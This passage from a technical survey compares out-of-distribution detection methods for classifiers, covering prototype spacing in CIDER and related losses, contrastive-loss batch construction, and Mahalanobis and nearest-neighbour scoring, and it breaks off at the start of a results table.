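Ming and colleagues illustrate the purpose of dispersion with a classifier trained on cats and dogs but not foxes. A fox looks somewhat like both, so its embedding should land between the two clusters. If the cat and dog prototypes are 60° apart, a fox halfway between them is 30° from each. If typical cats are 20° from their prototype, the fox is hard to tell from an unusual cat. If the prototypes were 90° apart, the fox would be 45° from each and much easier to detect. The argument assumes that the fox stays halfway between the prototypes as they move apart, but neither loss guarantees this, because the network never trains on foxes.

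### How far apart the prototypes can be

Two classes can sit on opposite sides of the sphere, but three or more can't all be opposite each other. Suppose every pair of $C$ prototypes has the same cosine $c$. The squared length of their sum is $C + C(C-1)c$, which can't be negative, so

$$c \geq -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

The largest possible equal angle between classes is therefore 180° for two classes, 96.4° for ten and 90.6° for 100. The same calculation shows that uneven spacing can't make the average cosine any lower.

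Ordinary training can produce this arrangement too. *BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) builds on neural collapse, an effect late in training in which each class clusters tightly around its mean and the class means approach equal spacing once the overall mean is subtracted.

Ming and colleagues measured the angles for networks trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The last column shows how much further OOD images were from their nearest prototype than CIFAR-10 images were.

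| Training loss | Between prototypes | From an image to its own prototype | Extra angle for OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.2° | 24.5° | 12.0° |
| SupCon | 75.5° | 22.1° | 29.9° |
| CIDER | 87.5° | 21.4° | 42.5° |

The angle between classes is 75.5° with SupCon and can be at most 96.4°. CIDER closes a little over half of that gap but barely changes compactness, so its advantage over SupCon comes mostly from spreading the classes.

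Dispersion explains only part of the results in the table. Moving from cross-entropy to SupCon increases the angle between prototypes by only about 8°, but it increases the extra angle for OOD images by 18°. OOD images are also farther from the prototypes than the fox example suggests. With CIDER, they were roughly 64° from the nearest prototype (21.4° plus 42.5°). A point halfway between two prototypes 87.5° apart would be only 44° from each. A point equally close to five perpendicular prototypes would be 63° from each, so many OOD images may lie among several classes instead of between two.

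The extra angle was smaller when the OOD images resembled the training data. With CIDER, it was 51.7° for photographs of house numbers but 31.4° for CIFAR-100, whose images of objects and animals resemble those in CIFAR-10.

### Results and ablation on CIFAR-100

In the main experiment, Ming and colleagues trained ResNet-34, a standard image network, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The OOD images came from one dataset of house numbers, one of textures and three of scenes. For both SupCon and CIDER, the OOD score was the distance from an input to one of its nearest neighbors among the training embeddings. The average FPR95 was 60.2% for SupCon and 40.9% for CIDER, compared with 83.1% for the softmax baseline with cross-entropy training.

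The choice of score doesn't explain the improvement over SupCon. When the Mahalanobis distance replaced nearest neighbors for both losses, average FPR95 was still lower, at 44.7% compared with 67.2% for SupCon.

To find out what each loss contributes, Ming and colleagues also trained with one at a time. The table gives AUROC.

| Loss | Average of five OOD sets | Places365 only |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness alone | 85.7% | 79.6% |
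| Dispersion alone | 54.1% | 54.8% |
| Both | 89.3% | 74.9% |

The dispersion loss alone performs close to chance because it spreads the prototypes apart without pulling each image toward the prototype of its own class. The compactness loss alone does about as well as SupCon, which had an average AUROC of 86.1%. The dispersion loss therefore accounts for essentially all of CIDER's advantage over SupCon in this experiment.

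Adding dispersion raised AUROC by 4.5 to 7.0 points on four of the five OOD test sets but lowered it by 4.8 points on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. One possible reason is that Places365 is unusually close to the training data. CIFAR-100 has classes for forests, mountains, roads and skyscrapers, and when Zhang and colleagues built OpenOOD v1.5, they removed 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped in meaning with the CIFAR classes. Any such images in a test set count as OOD although they show a known class, so a better detector of unknown classes would lose points for accepting them. Overlap may not be the whole explanation, since CIDER also struggles with OOD images that merely resemble its training classes.

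### CIDER on near-OOD and far-OOD images

Zhang and colleagues tested CIDER on four sets of training classes and reported results for near-OOD and far-OOD images separately. ImageNet-1K is the full ImageNet collection, and ImageNet-200 contains 200 of its classes. The softmax baseline in the table uses a network trained with cross-entropy, and all figures are AUROC.

| Training classes | CIDER, near | Softmax, near | CIDER, far | Softmax, far |
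|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7% | 88.0% | 94.7% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 80.3% | 80.5% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | 80.6% | 83.3% | 90.7% | 90.1% |
| ImageNet-1K | 69.0% | 76.0% | 92.2% | 85.2% |

CIDER beats the softmax baseline on far-OOD images in all four cases. On near-OOD images it beats the baseline only for CIFAR-10, and it trails by about seven points on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. The near-OOD result fits poorly with the argument for dispersion, because the fox used to motivate that argument is a near-OOD example.

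Some of the far-OOD advantage comes from the scoring method. CIDER uses nearest neighbors by default, and the benchmark also tests a nearest-neighbor score on networks trained with plain cross-entropy. These networks outperformed CIDER on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, with far-OOD AUROCs of 82.4% and 93.2%, but trailed it by about two points on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K.

Unlike in the original experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the smaller ResNet-18 for the CIFAR datasets and ImageNet-200 in their benchmark, and for ImageNet-1K they fine-tuned a pretrained network instead of training from scratch. They point out that most OOD datasets in earlier papers would count as far-OOD. That is true of the house numbers, textures and Places365 images in the original CIFAR-100 test, so the large average improvement on that test is weak evidence of better near-OOD detection.

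### Learned and fixed prototypes

CIDER updates each class prototype as a running average of that class's embeddings. Feng, Jin and Wang (2024), in *CASE*, instead learn the class centers by gradient descent, along with the network's weights. They argue that centers estimated from a batch can be inaccurate when the batch has few examples of a class, although CIDER's running average should reduce that problem.

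CASE also has a compactness loss and a separability loss. Its compactness loss divides the squared distances between unit vectors by a number $s$, which the network computes for each input, and then applies softmax. Since the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, this is the same as CIDER's compactness loss with a temperature of $s/2$. The main change is that each example gets its own temperature during training.

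On CIFAR-100, adding the separability loss reduced average FPR95 across nine OOD datasets from 52.6% to 47.3% and raised AUROC from 87.7% to 88.7%. This one-point AUROC gain is much smaller than the 3.7 points from dispersion in CIDER. Cross-entropy had an FPR95 of 77.2% with the same kind of score, so most of CASE's improvement over it was present without the separability loss.

These averages call for some caution. The nine datasets include resized images from LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, and Zhang and colleagues left such images out of their benchmark because visible artifacts make them trivial to detect. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, Hsu and colleagues' Generalized ODIN had a lower FPR95 than CASE (17.1% against 20.2%), even though it uses no loss to separate class centers.

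Zou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, take the opposite approach and place the prototypes before training begins. Their method, DHE, first minimizes an "angular spread loss" on the prototypes alone, and they prove that this reaches the maximum dispersion. A contrastive loss then trains the network to bring each example close to its class prototype. They argue that most existing methods get stuck in local optima and that DHE avoids this. They report that DHE reduces FPR95 on CIFAR-100 by 5.37% compared with the best previous methods and is more than twice as computationally efficient.

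With many classes, the average angle between prototypes can barely be increased. Random directions in 128 dimensions, the size of CIDER's embeddings, are already about 90° apart on average, and the limit for 100 classes is 90.6°. But the closest of the 4,950 pairs of random prototypes would typically be only about 70° apart. Spreading the prototypes in advance mainly moves such close pairs apart.

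A drawback of equal spacing is that it treats cats and dogs as no more alike than cats and trucks. Feng and colleagues object that fixed centers can't adapt to similarities between classes. In their main comparison of losses on CIFAR-100, CASE, which learns its centers, had an FPR95 of 47.3%, compared with 52.5% for an earlier method with fixed, evenly spaced centers. The two methods also differ in other ways, so this result doesn't settle whether learned centers are better.

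Prototypes can be fixed in advance without being evenly spaced. In *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, Kasarla, van Spengler and Mettes (2025) arrange them according to a class hierarchy. CIFAR-100 comes with one, in which each class belongs to a broader group. Classes in the same group are two steps apart in the hierarchy, and classes in different groups are four steps apart. The method places the prototypes in hyperbolic space so that the distances between them match these path lengths as closely as possible. The volume of hyperbolic space grows very quickly with distance from the center, as the number of branches does in a tree.

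Related classes therefore stay relatively close together, which is the opposite of what DHE is designed to do. Even so, the method had an FPR95 of 35.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 43.2% for the published CIDER model. Good far-OOD detection evidently doesn't require equal spacing, although the change of geometry makes the effect of the hierarchy hard to isolate.

### Several prototypes per class

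A single prototype suits a class whose examples all look alike. But negative film reviews can be sarcastic one-liners or long complaints about the plot, and pulling both toward the same point may discard useful differences. *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Gong et al., 2024) introduces PALM, which gives every class several prototypes, usually six on CIFAR-100.

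Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a model similar to PALM's. If $\mu_{c,j}$ is prototype $j$ of class $c$, the probability of the correct class $y$ is

$$p(y \mid z) = \frac{\sum_j w_{y,j}\, e^{z \cdot \mu_{y,j}/\tau}}{\sum_c \sum_j w_{c,j}\, e^{z \cdot \mu_{c,j}/\tau}}$$

The weight $w_{c,j}$ measures how much of the example belongs to that prototype, so an image can be mostly one variety of its class and partly another. With one prototype per class and equal weights, the negative logarithm of this probability is CIDER's compactness loss. Another loss pulls prototypes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart.

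PALM's loss pushes prototypes of different classes apart, but when Peng and colleagues trained PALM on CIFAR-100, some of these prototypes still almost merged. They counted a prototype as colliding if its cosine similarity with the nearest prototype of another class was above 0.99, an angle of less than about 8°. They found that 55 of PALM's 600 prototypes collided. (The paper's text gives 55 pairs, but its percentage, 9.17%, matches 55 prototypes.) The collisions involved similar classes, such as leopards and tigers, roses and tulips, or buses and trains.

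They attribute the collisions to PALM's fixed number of prototypes, since a class with little variety doesn't need six. Their method, APEX, chooses a number for each class before training:

1. It computes an embedding for every training image with DINOv2, a large pretrained image model.
2. For each class, it fits Gaussian mixtures, which describe the embeddings as a combination of several clouds, with different numbers of clouds.
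3. It picks the number with the lowest Bayesian information criterion, $N \ln n - 2 \ln \hat{L}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters in the mixture, $n$ is the number of images in the class and $\hat{L}$ is the likelihood of the best fit. An extra cloud has to improve the fit enough to justify its extra parameters.

With these values, the collisions disappeared and average FPR95 on far-OOD images fell from 33.4% to 30.1%. A new OOD score reduced it further, to 29.3%. However, the closest pair of prototypes was still not clearly separated. They were about 9° apart, with a cosine of 0.987, just under the threshold for a collision.

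A control experiment also weakens the explanation. When Peng and colleagues kept the same set of numbers but randomly assigned them to the wrong classes, 18 collisions remained, yet FPR95 was 30.8%, which preserves most of the improvement over PALM. The 0.7 points lost are smaller than the standard deviation of 1.3 points that they report for the correct assignment. The detection results therefore don't support their conclusion from this experiment that matching the numbers to the classes is essential.

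CIDER's results also vary considerably between papers. In the comparison by Peng and colleagues, its average FPR95 on the five original datasets is 47.0% instead of 40.9%. Results on individual datasets differ much more, with 72.0% instead of 46.0% on iSUN and 16.2% instead of 30.2% on LSUN. A difference of a few points between two methods can easily result from differences in training and testing.

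### Results from 2025 and 2026

Using more prototypes has improved far-OOD detection considerably, but progress on near-OOD images has been slower. The table shows near-OOD AUROC with CIFAR-100 as the training data. The two papers used different OOD images, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Kasarla and colleagues (2025) | Peng and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, softmax score | 77.5% | 72.3% |
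| Cross-entropy, nearest neighbors | 78.5% | – |
| SupCon, nearest neighbors | – | 79.0% |
| CIDER | 75.4% | 77.2% |
| PALM | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Hyperbolic prototypes | 78.5% | – |
| APEX | – | 81.0% |

In both comparisons, CIDER scores below a simpler alternative, either cross-entropy or SupCon with a nearest-neighbor score. PALM is ahead of those alternatives by less than one point, and APEX is two points ahead of SupCon. The order is quite different in the paper by Kasarla and colleagues, which reports an overall FPR95, where lower is better, of 48.0% for cross-entropy with nearest neighbors, 43.2% for CIDER and 38.3% for PALM.

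Dispersion may also matter less when training starts from a pretrained network. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes and found an average FPR95 of 37.9% for SupCon, 37.5% for CIDER, 33.9% for PALM and 32.4% for APEX. The gap between SupCon and CIDER was 0.4 points, compared with almost 20 points in the original CIFAR-100 experiment.

Wang and colleagues try to detect near-OOD inputs from the length of their embeddings, information that SupCon and CIDER discard when they rescale every embedding to length 1. If ten class means have equal lengths and are as far apart as possible, the midpoint of any two is two-thirds as far from the overall center as the means are. An input between two classes may therefore have a shorter embedding, measured from that center, than a typical member of either class. Their method mixes the embeddings of training examples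 from different classes to create artificial OOD embeddings, and trains the network to keep these short.

On ImageNet-200, Wang and colleagues report a near-OOD AUROC of 84.2%, compared with 80.7% for CIDER. Length alone is not a reliable score. In their tests it gave the best result on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 92.4%, but was worse than chance on CIFAR-100, at 43.1%. For ImageNet-200 they used the maximum softmax probability instead.

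Results from outside image classification raise further doubts about the dispersion loss. Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026), in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested detectors on 158 time-series datasets, such as heart recordings and motion data. They trained on one dataset at a time and used the others as OOD data, counting data from the same kind of source as near-OOD. On the datasets with several simultaneous measurements, CIDER's near-OOD AUROC was 92.7%, while SupCon reached 91.6% with nearest neighbors and 93.4% with a version of the Mahalanobis distance. On the datasets with a single measurement, CIDER was slightly behind SupCon with either score.

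Lunardi and colleagues also built their method one part at a time. Replacing ordinary cross-entropy with a softmax over cosines between embeddings and class prototypes raised near-OOD AUROC, measured with a nearest-neighbor score, from 85.8% to 92.9%. When they later added CIDER's dispersion loss, AUROC fell from above 95% to 93.8%, and they left that loss out of the final method.

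## How the loss is computed from a training batch

The margin loss and SupCon compare an example only with the others in its batch. Zhou and colleagues trained on batches of 32 texts, so in one pass through the 67,349 training sentences of SST-2, each sentence is compared with just 31 randomly chosen others.

### One training step

With the margin loss, a training step goes as follows:

1. Draw $M$ labeled examples from the training set.
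2. Run each one through the network once to get $M$ embeddings.
3. Compute the squared distance between every two embeddings and store the results in an $M \times M$ matrix.
4. Mark which entries compare two examples of the same class and which compare different classes. Leave out the diagonal, where each example meets itself.
5. Take the largest same-class entry as the margin.
6. In each row, average the squared distances to the positives, then average the shortfalls of the negatives.
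7. Add up these averages over all rows and divide by $dM$, which gives the margin loss.
8. Multiply it by $\lambda$, add the cross-entropy, and update the weights by gradient descent.

In pseudocode, the whole step is short:

```
X, y   = sample_batch(M)
H      = network(X)                      # M embeddings of d numbers
D      = squared_distances(H)            # M x M
same   = (y[i] == y[j]) and (i != j)     # M x M, entries 1 or 0
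diff   = (y[i] != y[j])                  # M x M, entries 1 or 0

margin  = max(D where same)              # 0 if there is no such pair
attract = row_sum(same * D) / max(row_sum(same), 1)
repel   = row_sum(diff * max(margin - D, 0)) / max(row_sum(diff), 1)

loss = cross_entropy(final_layer(H), y)
       + lambda * sum(attract + repel) / (d * M)
update the weights with the gradient of loss
```

A batch of 32 images contains 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs. A network that takes two images at a time, like the early ones for face verification, would compute 992 embeddings to cover them all. Masana and colleagues instead ran each image through a single network and then formed pairs from the embeddings, which requires only 32 embeddings.

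A batch of 512 examples, the size CIDER uses, has 130,816 pairs, but the similarity matrix takes up only about a megabyte. Large batches need a lot of memory because training has to keep the network's intermediate results for every example until it has computed the gradient.

Zhou and colleagues trained for ten passes through the data, with $\lambda = 2$ for RoBERTa and $\lambda = 0.2$ for BERT, an older pretrained Transformer. They chose $\lambda$ using ID validation data, looking for a low contrastive loss without a drop in accuracy. This requires no OOD examples, but the contrastive loss is an imperfect guide because the network can also lower it by shrinking all the embeddings.

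### Anchors without positives

With $C$ equally common classes, an anchor has $(M-1)/C$ positives on average, and the probability that it has none is $(1 - 1/C)^{M-1}$.

| Batch size | Classes | Average positives | Anchors with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 | 15.5 | almost 0% |
| 32 | 6 | 5.2 | 0.4% |
| 32 | 20 | 1.55 | 20% |
| 16 | 20 | 0.75 | 46% |
| 32 | 150 | 0.21 | 81% |
| 512 | 150 | 3.4 | 3% |

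Zhou and colleagues use datasets with two, six or 20 classes, so the problem mainly affects their newsgroup classifier, which has 20. It would be much worse for a dialog system with 150 intents. Some later work also uses smaller batches. For example, *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) trained RoBERTa with the same margin loss on 16 texts at a time.

The attraction term is an average over an anchor's positives, so for an anchor without any, the code divides zero by zero and gets NaN, "not a number". This makes the loss for the whole batch NaN, and the next update makes the network's weights NaN too. A SupCon implementation hosted by CNR, Italy's national research council, divides by the number of positives without checking that there are any. That is safe if the batch contains two altered copies of every image, such as different crops, because each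 copy is a positive for the other. CIDER's training also uses two copies. Zhou and colleagues avoid such alterations because they are hard to apply to text.

The pseudocode above divides by at least 1, so an anchor without positives has zero attraction. It still has negatives, so the margin loss can push it away from other classes. In SupCon, an anchor without positives contributes nothing, although it still serves as a negative for other anchors.

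Skipping anchors that have no positive weakens attraction relative to repulsion in the margin loss. With 150 classes and a batch of 32, only about six anchors have a positive, so the total attraction is about a fifth of what it would be if every anchor had one, while repulsion keeps its full weight. Averaging the attraction over those six anchors would restore the balance, but the attraction term would vary more from batch to batch.

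About 3% of such batches have no same-class pair, and so no distance from which to compute the margin. If the code sets the margin to zero in that case, the margin loss is also zero and the step trains on cross-entropy alone.

### A margin that depends on one pair

A single mislabeled example can widen the adaptive margin for the whole batch, so even a few labeling errors matter. If 1% of the labels in a two-class dataset are wrong, about 28% of batches of 32 contain at least one mislabeled example, and the margin jumps in those batches if the clusters are well separated. With batches of 512, over 99% contain a mislabeled example, so the margin is steadier but almost always too wide.

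Even with perfect labels, the largest same-class distance tends to grow with batch size because there are more pairs. A balanced two-class batch has 240 same-class pairs at size 32 and 65,280 at size 512. If the embeddings of a class varied along a single direction, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the two most distant of 16 examples would be about 3.5 apart on average. Among 256 examples, they would be more than 5.5 apart, and the squared distance, which sets the margin, would more than double. If the embeddings varied equally in a thousand directions, all the distances would be similar, and the growth would be only a few percent. A value of $\lambda$ chosen at one batch size may therefore not suit another.

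Margins chosen before training don't have this problem. *PolyLingua* (Lotfi Rezaabad, Khanal and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to identify the language of a request to a digital assistant, with a larger margin for languages that are easy to confuse, such as Spanish and Portuguese. Someone therefore has to list the confusable pairs and choose the margin sizes.

The printed formula also seems to apply the margin in the wrong direction. It subtracts the margin from the scores of the incorrect languages, which makes the loss smaller. If the correct language scores 2 and an incorrect one scores 1, softmax gives the correct language a probability of 73%. Subtracting a margin of 1 from the incorrect score raises this to 88%, so training does less to separate the two languages. CosFace subtracts the margin from the correct class's score, which has the opposite effect.

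### Larger batches, balanced sampling and hard examples

The simplest way to get more positives is to use a larger batch, but the benefit can be small. In *Context-Enriched Contrastive Loss* (2025), SupCon's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 93.0% with batches of 16 to 94.7% with batches of 256. *A Tale of Two Classes* (2025) found that larger batches slightly reduced performance on datasets with two classes of unequal size, and attributes this to the larger number of positives per anchor, which encourages collapse. This may matter for sentiment classifiers, which also have two classes, although the classes in SST-2 are fairly balanced.

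*Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution* (2025) used batches of up to 6,000 images, which left too little GPU memory for higher image resolutions.

A class-balanced sampler chooses the classes first and then the examples, which yields more positives from the same batch size. With 20 classes, it might pick eight and draw four texts from each, so every anchor has exactly three positives and 28 negatives. But each batch omits 12 of the 20 classes, and texts from rare classes repeat often, which makes them easier to memorize. The cross-entropy also weights all classes equally, which can make the classifier predict rare classes too often.

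Hard-example mining selects pairs that still have a large loss, such as a negative review that sits close to the positive cluster. Masana and colleagues note that many researchers have found this important for faster or better training, and used a form of it themselves. The margin loss is already zero for negatives beyond the margin, but the average still includes them. If only one of an anchor's 16 negatives is too close, its contribution to the loss is divided by 16. Mining would keep the full contribution, and finding the closest negative takes almost no extra computation once the distance matrix exists. However, mislabeled examples look just like hard ones, so mining selects them more often than random sampling does.

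### Queues of past embeddings

The loss can also use examples from earlier batches. *Cross-Batch Memory for Embedding Learning* (2019) stores recent embeddings and compares the current batch with them. With 20 equally common classes, a queue of 1,000 embeddings gives each anchor about 50 extra positives. Storing 1,000 embeddings of 1,024 numbers takes only about four megabytes, and the network doesn't have to process the old examples again.

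The stored embeddings go out of date because the network's weights keep changing. *Cross-Batch Memory for Embedding Learning* measures this drift as the squared distance between the embeddings of the same input at two different training steps. Over ten steps the drift was consistently small, and it slowed further as the learning rate fell. *Adaptive Cross Batch Normalization for Metric Learning* (2023) corrects for drift by shifting and rescaling the stored embeddings so that their mean and standard deviation match those of the current embeddings. Shifting and rescaling can't undo more complicated changes, such as a rotation of the whole embedding space.

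An adaptive margin would make a queue riskier because the margin would be the maximum over many more pairs, some of which would include outdated embeddings. If the clusters had tightened since the network computed those embeddings, the margin would stay too wide.

Almpanakis and Kreshuk (2026), in *Dataset-Level Regularization for Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning*, compared the errors from small batches with those from outdated embeddings in image networks trained without class labels. The loss for these networks includes a term meant to keep the embeddings spread out. That term's gradient on a small batch sometimes pointed against its gradient on the whole dataset. Targets computed from the whole dataset gave the right gradient at first but became less accurate as the network changed, though they lost accuracy more slowly late in training.

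Almpanakis and Kreshuk's method recomputes such targets periodically, which requires running the entire training set through the network each time. Compared with SimCLR, a common contrastive method that uses only the current batch, a contrastive version of their method raised nearest-neighbor classification accuracy by 10.8 points on two-dimensional biomedical images and 2.3 points on everyday photographs. The gains were largest at small batch sizes. Using the whole dataset did not solve class imbalance, because common classes still dominated the targets unless Almpanakis and Kreshuk reweighted them.

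### Running-average prototypes

Prototypes need even less storage than a queue, since there is only one vector per class. In CIDER, each new embedding $z$ of class $c$ moves the prototype of that class slightly:

$$\mu_c \leftarrow \frac{\alpha\mu_c + (1-\alpha)z}{\lVert \alpha\mu_c + (1-\alpha)z \rVert}$$

By default $\alpha$ is 0.95, so the new embedding gets a weight of 5% before the prototype is rescaled to length 1. An old embedding's influence halves after roughly 14 more examples of its class. With CIFAR-100, a batch of 512 images with two copies of each provides about ten embeddings per class, so a prototype keeps about 60% of its old value at each step. With a batch of 32 images, the same change takes 16 steps. The prototype averages about the same number of examples in both cases, but with the smaller batch more of them come from older versions of the network.

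Every example now has a prototype of its own class to move toward, even if it is the only member of that class in the batch. The dispersion loss depends only on the prototypes, so its gradient can reach the network only through the current embedding's 5% share of an updated prototype. If the code treats the updated prototypes as constants, the dispersion loss has no effect on training.

Ming and colleagues found that CIDER detected OOD images better than SupCon at each of several batch sizes. They attribute this to the prototypes, which capture the average of each class and so reduce the dependence on the batch. This is plausible, but CIDER also has a dispersion loss, which could explain the advantage instead.

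They also tested other values of $\alpha$. On CIFAR-10, values between 0.95 and 0.99 worked best. On CIFAR-100, they describe 0.5 as the best value, with an average FPR95 of 44.4%, although their main experiment has a better result of 40.9%. In a separate stability test, three runs on CIFAR-100 also averaged 44.4%, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. With so much variation between runs, it is unclear whether 0.5 or 0.95 works better on CIFAR-100.

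In another of their tests, running averages did better than prototypes learned by gradient descent, with an average FPR95 of 12.6% compared with 17.7% over three runs on CIFAR-10. Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?*, use running averages for several prototypes per class, partly to filter out noise from sampling small batches.

Learned prototypes can still help when batches are very small. *PAST-TIDE* (2026) describes a classifier trained with a batch size of eight to decide whether a text supports a position, opposes it or does neither. In early experiments with SupCon, the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, varied by up to eight points between splits of the data. The paper traces this to batches with too few examples of one class. If the three classes were equally common, about 12% of batches would lack one of them.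 Learned prototypes removed almost all the variation.

Several other recent papers also test prototypes or class averages at different batch sizes:

- In *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* (2025), fixed prototypes at right angles to each other gave about the same accuracy on CIFAR-100 with batches of 32 as SupCon did with batches of 2,048.
- Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compare each image with class averages computed from the current batch. On ImageNet, this reached 79.3% accuracy with batches of 2,048, while SupCon reached 78.7% with batches of 4,096. An example that is alone in its class would be its own average, however, so this approach still needs batches with several examples per class.
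- *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) found that its prototype-based loss worked better with larger batches, and acknowledges this as a practical drawback.

These three tests measured classification accuracy, so they give only indirect evidence about OOD detection.

### Adding known outliers to the batch

If OOD images are available for training, they can be added to the batch as negatives. Masana and colleagues call this out-of-distribution mining. They multiply the loss for each pair by $z$, which is 0 if both images are OOD and 1 otherwise. In practice, they never form pairs of two OOD images, so the ordinary pairwise loss can be used unchanged. In every second batch, a quarter of their pairs combined an in-distribution training image with an OOD image.

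The pseudocode for the margin loss needs only a small change. Every outlier gets the label −1, and two examples count as the same class only if their labels match and are not −1. Two outliers then form neither a same-class pair nor a different-class pair. The cross-entropy must exclude outliers because the final layer has no class for them.

Suppose a batch of 32 has 12 positive reviews, 12 negative reviews and eight outliers. Its 496 pairs are then:

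- 132 pairs of reviews from the same class, which attract each other
- 144 pairs of reviews from different classes, which repel each other if they are closer than the margin
- 192 pairs of a review and an outlier, which also repel each other within the margin
- 28 pairs of outliers, which the loss ignores

The outliers have no positives, so the code again has to avoid dividing by zero. They also make up eight of each review's 20 negatives, and because the repulsion term is an average over the negatives, they weaken the push between positive and negative reviews.

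*Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers* treats the artificial outliers as a class of their own, so the largest same-class distance in the batch, which sets the margin, can be the distance between two outliers. If the outliers are more varied than the real classes, they determine the margin for the real classes too.

*OOD Aware Supervised Contrastive Learning* adds a term to SupCon that pushes outliers away from ID examples. Like the method of Masana and colleagues, it does not constrain how similar the outliers are to each other. Lunardi and colleagues also push outliers away from each other. In their time-series detector, an outlier's only positive is an altered copy of itself, and its negatives are all other outliers and the ID examples.

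## Scoring an input by its distance from the class clusters

After training, a detector computes an OOD score from the position of an input's embedding. The score can be the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, the distance to nearby training examples, or the cosine similarity with them. Computing these scores doesn't require changing the trained network, so they also work on classifiers trained without a contrastive loss.

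### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean of each class and a single covariance matrix that all classes share:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h_i \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (h_i-\mu_c)(h_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of training examples in class $c$ and $N$ is the total. The matrix $\Sigma$ records how far embeddings typically stray from their own class mean in each direction. The OOD score of a new embedding $h$ is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

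$$S_{Maha}(x) = \min_c\, (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

The inverse matrix divides each deviation by the usual spread in that direction. Suppose reviews typically differ from their class mean by 3 units horizontally and 0.5 vertically, with no correlation between the two. A point 3 units to the right of the nearest mean scores (3/3)² = 1, while a point 3 units above that mean scores (3/0.5)² = 36, even though both have the same Euclidean distance from it.

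Zhou and colleagues print a minus sign in front of the minimum, which would give the most distant inputs the lowest scores. This contradicts their own convention that a higher score means OOD, so the formula above omits the minus sign. Lee and colleagues also have a minus sign, but theirs is correct because their score measures confidence that an input is ID.

The shared covariance matrix connects this score to softmax. If each class is a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance and all classes are equally common, the probability of each class is a softmax over the logits

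$$z_c = \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} h - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

The logarithm of the Gaussian density also contains the term $-\tfrac{1}{2}h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$, but this is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. Without it, the classifier's probabilities don't show whether an input is far from all the classes. For example, if embeddings have one dimension, and negative and positive reviews are centered at −3 and +3 with a standard deviation of 1, an input at 10 gets logits of 25.5 for positive and −34.5 for negative. Softmax then gives the positive class a probability of almost 100%, even though the input's squared distance from the nearest mean is 49.

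Lee and colleagues found that assigning images to the nearest class mean by Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as softmax. To test detection, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used images of house numbers as OOD data. The Mahalanobis score lowered FPR95 to 45.5%, from 67.5% with the softmax baseline. Two additions produced a larger drop, to 3.6%. One combined scores from several layers of the network, and the other altered each image slightly before scoring to make it look more ID.

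*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) splits the distance into contributions from different directions. It concludes that directions in which the training embeddings barely vary are critical for detection, even though they may be of little use for classification. For instance, every film review expresses an opinion, so a feature representing this would hardly vary between reviews and wouldn't help separate positive from negative ones. The train question could still differ from all the reviews on this feature, but Euclidean distance would barely reflect the difference.

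### Nearest neighbors and cosine similarity

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoid the Gaussian assumption, which their embeddings failed in a statistical test. Their score works as follows:

1. Rescale every training embedding to length 1 and store it.
2. Rescale the new embedding in the same way to get $z$.
3. Sort the stored embeddings by their Euclidean distance from $z$.
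4. Use the distance to the $k$-th nearest one, $z_{(k)}$, as the OOD score.

$$S_{kNN}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

The cosine score compares directions instead:

$$S_{cos}(x) = 1 - \max_i\, z \cdot z_i$$

where $z_i$ are the stored embeddings. For unit vectors, this is half the squared distance to the nearest neighbor, so it ranks inputs exactly as the nearest-neighbor score does with $k = 1$. A larger $k$ is safer when the training set contains strays. If one timetable question has slipped into the film reviews, every similar question will have a close neighbor at $k = 1$ but probably not at $k = 50$, the value Sun and colleagues used for CIFAR-10.

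For ImageNet, Sun and colleagues used $k = 1{,}000$. Keeping a random 1% of the training embeddings and reducing $k$ to 10 raised FPR95 only from 38.5% to 39.2%, so the detector doesn't need to store the whole training set. Nearest-neighbor scoring also doesn't require inverting $\Sigma$, which they note can be numerically unstable. With two classes and 1,024-dimensional embeddings, $\Sigma$ has no inverse if there are fewer than 1,026 examples. A loss that drives classes toward collapse also leaves almost no spread in some directions, so inverting $\Sigma$ means dividing by values near zero.

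The table gives average FPR95 from their experiments.

| Training images | Loss | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
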